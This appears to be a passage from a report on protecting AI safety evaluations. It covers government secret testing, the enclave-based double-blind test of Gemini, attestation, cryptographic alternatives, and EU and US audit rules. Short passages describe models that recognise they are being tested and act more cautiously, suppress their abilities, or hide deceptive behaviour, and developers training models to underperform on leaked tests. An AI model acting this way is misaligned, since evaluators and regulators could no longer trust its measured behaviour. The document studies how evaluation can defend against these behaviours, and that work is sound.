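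This fills a gap left by the nuclear classifier, because a single agency can run the same secret test on every company's model, so the agency, at least, can compare them. Developers don't have to see the questions, so they have less opportunity to tune their models to the test, although the questions would still reach a developer's servers if the model were tested there. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy also stops attackers from working out which techniques the government can detect.

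Hickok objects that hardly anyone can check the verdict. Developers without clearance may not learn how the government reached it, and smaller companies and outside researchers can't find out where the threshold is or whether the agency applies it consistently. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised the rules for taking part by early August but had not published them. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

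A developer told only that its model crossed the threshold knows it needs stronger safeguards, but not which ones. The nuclear approach is more useful here because the developer can build safeguards around a list of warning signs. The government could provide both a verdict from the classified test and unclassified indicators based on what the test found.

The government could also let someone outside the testing agency check the test. Hickok notes that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. Auditors with clearance could inspect the questions, rerun a sample and publish a short statement on whether the agency had treated every company's model alike. The STREAM reporting standard recommends a similar approach for sensitive biological tests.

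## Double-blind evaluation: testing Gemini without showing Google the prompts

A government agency can classify its test questions, but a developer's computers still receive them if the test runs on the developer's servers. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced that they had addressed this problem by running a Gemini model on private prompts inside a secure enclave on Google's cloud. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights.

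Two of the partners were MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which supplied the prompts. The others were OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI companies.

### How an enclave hides data from the machine's owner

Cloud customers run their programs on another company's computers. In the joint technical report on the pilot, Trask and colleagues write that the cloud company could in theory read a customer's data while the computer works on it, or run a different program from the one the customer requested and send back false results. An enclave is meant to prevent both.

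The protection depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The protection fails if the secret numbers leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates.

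The chip creates a separate encryption key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. A cloud employee who pulled out the memory or the disk would find only scrambled data.

Companies already use enclaves to protect individual customers' data. With Google's Private AI Compute, a user's device checks the identity of Google's server before sending it an encrypted request, and the system discards the request and the response when the session ends. The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025) reports Google's promise that nobody but the user can access the data, "not even Google."

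Encryption doesn't protect the data if the program inside the enclave leaks it. An administrator might log in remotely and change the program after the customer has checked it, or the program might copy the data somewhere else. The enclave's software therefore needs remote login switched off and very few ways to send data out. The customer also needs to be able to confirm that the enclave is running exactly this software.

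The confirmation relies on hashes, short codes that change if anything in a file changes. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes the hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed report is the attestation. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at start-up, so the customer can open an encrypted channel to that enclave and no other machine.

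A hash identifies the program the enclave is running but doesn't show what the program does. To check that, customers need the source code to be public and the builds to be reproducible, meaning that the code always compiles to exactly the same file. Anyone can then build the program, compute its hash and compare it with the attestation. If the operator has substituted another program, one honest person can expose the substitution by publishing the mismatch.

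Before sending any data, the customer checks the signature and compares every hash with the expected value. The customer also sends the enclave a random number that must appear in the report, so that an old report can't be reused.

Customers still have to trust AMD and Intel, because the companies don't publish the lowest layers of software on their chips and customers can't rebuild those layers. Trask and colleagues reply that customers already depend on the same companies for the signature. They add that these layers are identical on every machine, so a cloud operator can't alter them to target one customer. They claim only that cheating with an enclave would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude.

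If the chip has a flaw, attackers can break into an enclave without the manufacturer's cooperation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who did this by studying patterns in the encrypted memory, sending malicious interrupts, and making two memory addresses point to the same location. Once a flaw is known, attestation lets customers refuse any enclave whose software predates the fix.

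### Two users who distrust each other

An evaluation puts two customers in the same enclave, and each wants protection from the other as well as from the cloud company. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with the millionaires' problem, a classic cryptography puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program, check the attestation and send in their balances. They don't have to trust each other, because they know what the program will do.

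A model test can work the same way. The biosecurity group supplies its 500 questions, the developer supplies the weights, and the program returns a score. But the millionaires could read the whole program. In a model test, the developer's code for running its model contains trade secrets, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading method. If each side has to approve code it can't read, the developer's code might send the questions to the developer, and the evaluator's might copy the weights.

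The proposed fix relies on the fact that a program that runs a language model is largely a series of standard operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, from public libraries like PyTorch. The developer only wants to hide how it arranges these operations, so it can black out the sensitive passages. An OpenMined tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code uses only functions on an approved list, which can include adding arrays but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can't read the hidden code but knows that the code can't send the questions out.

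This doesn't limit what the approved output can reveal. If the evaluator's hidden code returns a score with 15 decimal places, the digits could encode a small piece of the weights, and repeated runs could extract more. A whole number from 0 to 500 carries only about 9 bits of information, so a cautious developer would insist on a rounded score and a limited number of runs.

### The seven steps

The procedure in the joint report uses PySyft, software that OpenMined has developed since 2017 for computing on data that the owner doesn't release.

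1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a commercial cloud, and pays for it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a fake model or fake prompts in the right format for the other to practise on. They can skip this step if both use a standard interface.
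5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with any secret passages blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, along with confirmation from syft-restrict that the hidden passages use only approved functions, and then approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

The side that starts the enclave can also switch it off but has no other special powers, so in principle it shouldn't matter whose cloud account the enclave runs on.

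### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined first tried this approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used no secret models or data. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, replaced the institute's confidential data.

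Anthropic and the institute each set up a server that held its real material and a fake version of it. A researcher could write the test using only the fake versions, then submit the code with rules for how it could use the real ones. Staff on both sides reviewed and signed the code. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU (GPUs are the chips that run most large AI models). Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services checked the attestation. The enclave then received the model and the five rows, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

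With everyone on a single call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time setting up and approving the test, which used five rows of public data. The total excludes the time each organisation needed to get internal permission for the trial. Trask and colleagues planned to judge the method partly by that time, but they don't report it.

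Some participants found the process too technical and wanted something like the lock icon that browsers show for a secure connection. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which was a serious gap in the protection. This was harmless with GPT-2, but a company would want to hide the design of its newest model. The blacked-out code in the later procedure is meant to close this gap.

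The trial showed that two organisations could complete the steps, but it did not show that either would risk valuable material in doing so. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* makes the same point and describes the use of real confidential material as the central milestone the trial did not reach.

### The Gemini pilot

In 2026, Google supplied the confidential weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI tested the model on AILuminate prompts that MLCommons had held in reserve. These prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In a separate run, Singapore's institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

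The enclave was a virtual machine on Google Cloud with a single H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. Google sent the weights over an encrypted connection. AVERI encrypted the prompts beforehand and decrypted the model's responses afterwards, and its staff graded them. Google then received a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*.

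The partners published no safety score, so the public can't learn from the pilot how safe Gemini is. The joint report also omits the number of prompts AVERI used and gives the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. The pilot didn't establish whether the model behaved the same way inside the enclave as it does for customers. The partners could check this without exposing any private prompts by running a public test both in the enclave and through Google's ordinary service, then publishing both scores.

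Google hid its weights from AVERI, but AVERI's staff could read both MLCommons' prompts and Gemini's responses, so MLCommons still had to trust an intermediary. The confidential report to Google could also leak prompts, because a qualitative account of what went wrong might quote or closely describe them. Google took little extra risk by letting AVERI read full responses and not just a score, since any customer can read Gemini's responses.

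Isaac and colleagues call the tested model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "frontier class", which is generous. Google released it in July 2025, a year before the pilot, and described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family. It probably wouldn't meet the Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model, because stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had been on the market for more than 12 months. A thief would gain much less from Flash-Lite's weights than from those of Google's best model. Still, Google used a commercial model whose weights it keeps secret, which is a big improvement on using GPT-2.

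### How much the evaluators had to trust Google

Google owned the model and also ran the cloud. Enclaves are designed to be secure even if the cloud company is dishonest, but the pilot fell short of that design in several ways, and each one left the evaluators more dependent on Google.

The pilot's most important shortfall was that it didn't fully test the approved list, which is the most original part of the method and distinguishes it from the millionaires' simple program. To use the list properly, Google would have had to run Gemini entirely on components from public libraries. The engineers decided this was too much work for the pilot, so some of Google's proprietary code stayed in place. Nobody outside Google could inspect all of that code or check it against the list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

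Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. In the 2024 trial, Microsoft and NVIDIA did the checking, and neither owned the model or the data. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators have to trust Google more because of its role in the check.

The evaluators couldn't fully make up for this by rebuilding the software themselves. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so an outsider who compiles the same code gets a different file. This weakens the safeguard that one honest person who finds a mismatched hash can expose a substitution.

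Part of the evidence that Google couldn't read the prompts therefore comes from Google. How much this matters depends on the threat. The pilot probably protects well against accidents, because the prompts never passed through the ordinary service, whose logs might end up in training data. Deliberate spying would have required someone at Google to hide a leak in the proprietary code or make the verification service approve altered software, and few people would take that risk for a handful of AILuminate prompts.

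The trade-off is different for the cybersecurity and government tests that Isaac and colleagues suggest as future uses. An intelligence agency with classified questions would have good reason to refuse a system that the tested company helps to verify. The agency could ask to use another company's cloud and choose its own verification service, but Google might not want its best model's weights on a competitor's machines, even if the weights were encrypted.

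Schnabl and colleagues point out that two sides could run the same test in enclaves from different manufacturers and later decide which attestation to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also puts the questions and weights in more places, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

The technical report states these weaknesses plainly, but Google's announcement mentions none of them. The report isn't an independent review, since all 30 authors belong to organisations that took part. Fifteen list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who also belongs to OpenMined. Google was also an early funder of PySyft.

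### Speed and size

The joint report says the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work. It takes this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and gives no measurement from the pilot. The 2024 account also relied on NVIDIA for this claim.

In separate tests at Microsoft, Rajore and colleagues found that switching on an H100's protection made Llama 2 7B take about 1% longer per item and Airavata, a Hindi language model, about 1.6% longer. The slowdown was about 5% for an image classifier and 18% for BERT, a much smaller language model. They timed only ten samples for each model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but there is a plausible reason for the pattern. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that encryption adds a delay each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work, and the delay matters more when the pieces are small. NVIDIA now claims that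 its newer Blackwell chips run at 98% of normal speed in the best case.

The 5% figure is therefore believable for large models, and a much larger slowdown could be acceptable in a safety test. If protection slowed a one-hour test by 20%, the evaluator would wait 12 more minutes.

Model size is a harder problem because the H100 in the pilot has only 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, it can hold at most 80 billion weights, and somewhat fewer in practice because the model also needs working memory. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 such chips, but Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the H100's protection did not extend across several GPUs. NVIDIA says its newer B200 and B300 systems can protect up to eight GPUs together, which would be enough for many models too large for one chip.

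The biggest models may need clusters of many machines, and Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to them, with encrypted connections between the machines. The 2024 account warns that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could reveal proprietary information about the model, and calls for research on the problem. With a cluster, an evaluator would also have more software to check.

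The main obstacle for now is people's time. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review hold the method back more than computing does, which is consistent with the 27 minutes of discussion in 2024. Some of this work should take less time with repetition, because a developer and an evaluator who have both approved the code could reuse it for the next model, as long as neither changes it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a general gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

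### Hospitals, cryptography and other alternatives

MLCommons had already dealt with a similar problem in medicine. Hospitals can't easily send patients' scans to a company that wants to test its AI model. With MLCommons' MedPerf platform, each hospital instead receives the model, runs it on its own data and sends back the results, so the patient data never leave the hospital.

For an AI safety test, this would mean sending the model to the biosecurity group, which developers of closed models refuse to do. MedPerf has since begun to address this problem for medical models. Trask and colleagues report that it has tested encrypted medical imaging models inside Confidential Space, the Google Cloud service that also hosted the Gemini pilot.

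A set owner and a developer can also use cryptography instead of special hardware. TRUCE, the system that Rajore and colleagues built in 2024, lets them choose between enclaves and a cryptographic method called EzPC, in which their machines exchange scrambled data and nobody has to trust a chip maker or a cloud company.

Cryptographic evaluation is very slow for large models. With Airavata, EzPC took about 1,460 times as long per item as an unprotected run, a much worse slowdown than with Llama 2 7B. The fastest protocols also assume that both sides follow them honestly, though slower ones can avoid this assumption. For a model like Gemini, cryptography would be slower than an enclave and would also reveal more, because both sides have to know the model's architecture.

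Secure computation looks more practical for the small models that many developers use to filter requests. EzPC needed about 1.3 seconds per item with BERT, so a set owner could run 1,000 private prompts through a filter of that size in about 22 minutes.

| Trial | Model | Cost of protection | Whom or what both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with a GPU (Rajore and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | About 1% more time | The chip makers and the enclave's software |
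| Enclave without a GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | About 48 times the cost of an ordinary GPU | Amazon, which supplies the enclave |
| Cryptography (Rajore and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | About 230 times as long | The cryptography, and each other to follow the protocol |
| Gemini pilot (Trask and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Not published | Intel, NVIDIA and Google |

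Schnabl and colleagues report a smaller cost, 21.7 times that of an ordinary GPU. But their prices are $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a factor of 48. The 21.7 figure matches their price for the same kind of processor without an enclave. They expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the cost to about five times that of an ordinary GPU, and measurements by Rajore and colleagues suggest it could fall much further.

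### Is it the same model that customers use?

An enclave can show which software it ran, but a customer also wants to know that the model being sold is the one that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues built their system to show this. The enclave hashes the model's weights and the test, runs the test, and signs a statement linking both hashes to the score. The developer and the auditor publish this statement in a public log. When a customer uses the model, it runs in a second enclave, which hashes the weights again and won't start if the hash doesn't match. The customer receives a signed statement with each response and could show it to a regulator if the model misbehaved.

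The prototype had to use a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B because the enclave had too little memory for the full one. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the full version scored 58.9% on a GPU. Other settings may account for part of the difference. If a developer tests a compressed model and sells the full one, a hash can prove that the tested model is a copy of the one sold, but not that the two are equally safe.

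The joint report on Gemini describes no such link between the weights in the enclave and the model that customers use. It also doesn't specify whether the enclave included the filters that Google's commercial service uses. A developer could cheat without seeing any prompts by putting a more cautious version of the model in the enclave. AVERI could check for this by sending the same ordinary requests to the enclave and the public service, but small differences would be hard to interpret because a model's responses vary from run to run.

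### What hidden prompts can't prove

In a double-blind run, the developer doesn't see the prompts, so it can't use them to train its model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities or to behave safely only on the tested tasks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives preventing such training as an important reason to keep a test secret.

But a double-blind run can't undo an earlier leak. If the model had trained on some of the prompts before the enclave started, the attestation would look the same. An enclave also can't stop a developer from tuning its model on AILuminate's practice prompts. The evaluator still needs the usual checks for contamination.

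A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as some agents did in the government institutes' joint exercise, and behave more cautiously. Hiding the prompts from its developer doesn't prevent this. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that evaluators need to examine a model's internal computations to find problems such as suppressed abilities, which tests of its responses can't reliably detect. It proposes an enclave that would show evaluators signals from inside the model without revealing the weights, and would limit how much information could leave. According to its analysis, the hardware is ready, but someone still has to build and test the tools for evaluators.

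Keeping the questions secret also doesn't ensure that they are good. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems, so an enclave running it would have returned precise, signed scores that were misleading.

Rajore and colleagues suggest checking a private set without publishing it by having an auditor read only 100 randomly chosen items. If 5% or more of the whole set is faulty, the chance that all 100 look fine is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a set were as bad as FrontierMath was, ten items would almost certainly be enough to reveal a problem, provided the auditor could recognise a wrong answer. But rejecting a set for a single fault would be too strict, because a set with errors in only 2% of its items would fail about 87% of the time. The auditor would do better to estimate the error rate from the sample and ask the owner to correct the rest.

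The biosecurity group would have to show the auditor a fifth of its 500 questions. To avoid this, it could use an AI model that reviews the questions inside an enclave and tells the auditor only the number of questions it flags. The auditor would then depend on the model's judgment, and Rajore and colleagues accept that such checks may miss some problems.

A dishonest owner could also show the auditor a good set and use a bad one in the test. The remedy is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a locked box. Before the audit, the owner gives the auditor and the developer every item in its own locked box. The owner can open individual boxes later but can't change what is inside. With cryptography alone, the owner would need a complicated proof that the test used the same items. An enclave is simpler because it can open the boxes and run only the questions inside.

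## What the EU Code of Practice and US audit laws require

Google volunteered for AVERI's enclave test of Gemini, but new rules in Europe and the United States put more pressure on developers to let outsiders check their work. These rules cover at length what a developer should show an evaluator and how the evaluator must protect it, with much less on how the developer must treat the evaluator's questions.

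### What the EU Code offers evaluators

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), sets out the most detailed terms in its safety and security chapter. Companies that sign the Code promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

A developer can skip the outside test if it can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It can also skip the test if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier one that qualifies as a reference. To use the second exception, the developer must show that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. A developer with leaked questions could train its model to get them wrong and use the low score to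 help avoid outside testing. The Code makes this harder by also requiring that the developer know of no other difference likely to increase the risk.

The access terms are good for the biosecurity group with its 500 questions. The developer should provide the model version with the fewest safeguards, which the group needs to measure knowledge, along with the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Where appropriate, the developer should also let the group examine the model's internal computations. It should give the group background information, such as training data and earlier test results, and enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score.

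The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests, but evaluators have often had less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to run 500 finished questions, but it is very little time to design a new test and fix its faults.

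In return, evaluators need expertise in the risk, proper information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they see.

### Storing and training on the questions

The Code requires a developer to complete a formal risk assessment before release. During this assessment, the developer may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's express permission. This is better than a ban on training alone because it also reduces the risk of accidental training. The Code's rule for monitoring after release is looser.

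After release, the developer may store and analyse outside evaluators' results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but it needs permission to train its models on the inputs or outputs. It might use the stored questions to improve a filter that screens users' requests. The model would then look safer on that test, even if the filter missed other dangerous questions. Many filters are small AI models, but the Code doesn't specify whether training them also requires permission.

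Evaluators don't always own the questions they use. AVERI, for example, tested Gemini with prompts that belonged to MLCommons. If an evaluator ran borrowed prompts through a developer's ordinary service, the Code would let the evaluator give the developer permission to keep them. An owner who wants a veto has to put it in the contract with the evaluator.

These promises also cover only independent external evaluators, whom the developer appoints or selects. A benchmark owner who buys access to a model probably can't rely on them, so ARC Prize would still need its own zero-data-retention agreements.

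The Code is much more specific about securing the developer's property than the evaluator's. Signatories promise to protect unreleased weights by using hardware enclaves with attestation where appropriate, and by keeping a register of every device that holds a copy. The terms for outside evaluations include no such measures for the evaluator's questions, and don't require the developer to record who has read them or to tell the evaluator about a leak.

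### Sharing tests with evaluators, rivals and the regulator

The Code's list of information for evaluators includes "test sets", as appropriate. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring developers to share their own evaluation sets. An outside evaluator could check a developer's private set for bad questions or rerun the test. But the list doesn't give the evaluator a right to use the set on a competitor's model, and the developer would probably forbid it.

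The Code only encourages developers to share with each other. Its introductory principles recognise that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure is efficient, but don't mention sharing evaluation questions. Lending a private set to a competitor therefore remains voluntary, as it is within the Frontier Model Forum.

Before release, developers must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. If five developers each ran SecureBio's 322 virology questions and sent five samples, the Office could receive up to 25 of the questions. EU confidentiality rules cover these reports, but lenders of hazardous questions can still expect the Office to see some of their questions.

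The sampling rule is in tension with the storage limit because a developer must report samples from each relevant evaluation but may not store an outside evaluator's inputs without permission. The simplest solution would be for the evaluator to choose the five samples at random and send them directly to the Office.

### Who has to follow the Code

The Code binds only companies that choose to sign it. But the EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market, and signing the Code is one way to show compliance. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the Code, includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to only about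 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

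These fines are for breaches of the Act, not of the Code. To fine a signatory that secretly kept the biosecurity group's 500 questions, the Commission would probably have to show that the developer had failed in its legal duty to evaluate the model properly. The Commission would first have to find out that the developer had kept the questions, and the Code gives evaluators no right to inspect a developer's logs.

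### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. From January 1, 2028, they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the Act's planning and disclosure rules.

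The audit checks compliance and doesn't necessarily involve testing a model. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the audit provisions don't mention access to the model. An auditor who wanted to rerun a dangerous-capability test could argue that the model was necessary material, and the developer could reply that its test records were enough.

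The auditor might get access to the developer's private evaluation sets in the same way, and could then look for errors like those in FrontierMath. The developer may insist that the auditor read them at the developer's premises without taking notes or making copies. The auditor has no matching right to restrict what the developer does with the auditor's test questions.

The audit report could also expose the test questions. It must describe the auditor's method, and the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. The developer can redact the public version to protect public safety, national security or its own trade secrets, but the auditor's secrets aren't among the listed reasons. Auditors would do better to leave test questions out of their reports.

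The Act does exempt the auditor's notes and working papers from freedom of information requests if they reach the state agency or the Attorney General. This exemption covers documents that the auditor prepared in connection with the audit, so it might not cover a test borrowed from SecureBio.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million.

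### California: rules about auditors

California's governor signed two AI audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. In *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Ramos reports that the governor's office called them the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI. Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier, so the claim makes sense only if it refers to standards for the audits themselves.

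SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier version of the bill, in which these were auditors that a state agency had designated for their expertise. They could check whether an AI system complied with state law or assess it against an advanced safety standard. AB 1405 began in 2025 as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with the state.

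SecureBio has to judge for itself whether a borrower has a suitable track record. A state list of approved auditors could save set owners some of that work. But the committee's definitions of an audit and an auditor don't include a right of access to a model or any protection for test questions. Even an expert auditor could store hazardous questions carelessly, so a set owner would need to know whether the state had checked the auditor's security.

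### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

Illinois lets a developer choose and pay its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, so it couldn't hire Scale AI as its auditor. A rival of Meta could, because the rule covers only financial interests between a developer and its own auditor.

Developers hire an auditor every year, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the next contract even though payment by result is banned. The EU Code requires developers to explain their choice of evaluator to the AI Office, which makes an odd choice easier to notice, but the developer still makes the decision.

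AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts model credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI and used to work at OpenAI, said AVERI took no compensation for the Gemini test. For larger-scale auditing, he suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, or that "auditees can pay but not select". He was most confident that auditors should adopt an explicit policy, because otherwise they could drift towards developers' money and weak standards, and he cited financial auditing as a cautionary example.

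Credits are less of a threat to independence than cash because an auditor can't pay salaries with them. An auditor that saves $200,000 on testing can still spend that money on something else, and a developer can stop giving credits. But an evaluator can't test a closed model without some help from its developer, and the Code itself requires signatories to give outside evaluators free access to released models. AVERI's policy seems a reasonable compromise, especially since AVERI gets credits from six companies and doesn't depend on any one of them.

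Auditors would be more independent if developers didn't choose them. A developer then couldn't avoid an evaluator with a particularly hard private test. But a developer that distrusts its auditor may share as little as the law allows. The European think tank interface has proposed that the AI Office accredit evaluators, partly so that developers feel confident about sharing information with them. The Office could assign each developer an evaluator from a list of accredited ones, and the developer would pay a standard fee. This would work only if there were enough qualified evaluators, and the Code's exception for developers that search for one and fail suggests that its drafters weren't sure there would be.

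### What more detailed rules could specify

Under the Code, "appropriate" access can mean best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative method. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what such access involves in practice, and they propose three levels of access, which they believe match the three standards.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
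|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's outputs and minimal information | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | A limited view inside the model and substantial information | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | A full view inside the model, the ability to tune it, and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the test | More innovative methods |

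These levels would make it easier to compare developers' claims about outside testing. A company that reported only an AL1 test of a much more capable model would need to explain why it gave the evaluator so little access. But the levels don't cover how well the evaluator's questions are protected. An evaluator can inspect the inside of a model through an interface while the developer keeps the weights, so even an AL3 evaluator might send all 500 questions to the developer's computers.

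Some safeguards for the developer could make it harder for the evaluator to keep its test private. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping records of which files an evaluator opens and what it does on the developer's servers. These records would help catch an evaluator who tried to steal the weights, but if they were detailed enough, they would also contain the test.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to test models during training too, because deceptive behaviour might appear partway through and be hidden by the end. MINT Research describes one form of this proposal in which the developer would run a fixed set of tests itself on successive versions of the model. The developer would not have to share unfinished models, but it would have the questions while it could still train on them.

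Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) offer a more detailed approach to security in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of six types of access, from sending questions to a model to examining its training data. For each risk, they propose technical, procedural or contractual safeguards and assign them to the developer, the evaluator or both. Their seven risk categories include model theft, accidental exposure and access that continues after a test ends, but none specifically covers a developer training on an evaluator's questions. Google supported the project, though the paper doesn't necessarily represent its views.

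A regulator could use the same method to protect test questions, rating how much harm a leak would do and setting safeguards to match. For ordinary refusal prompts, it might require the developer to name the staff who can read them, delete the prompts by a fixed date and report any leak. The ban on training could explicitly cover filters, and storing a borrowed test could require its owner's approval. For questions that would help someone make a weapon, the regulator could require an enclave or a test on the evaluator's own premises. Enclaves may not yet be practical for the largest models, so requiring one in every case could delay the most important tests.
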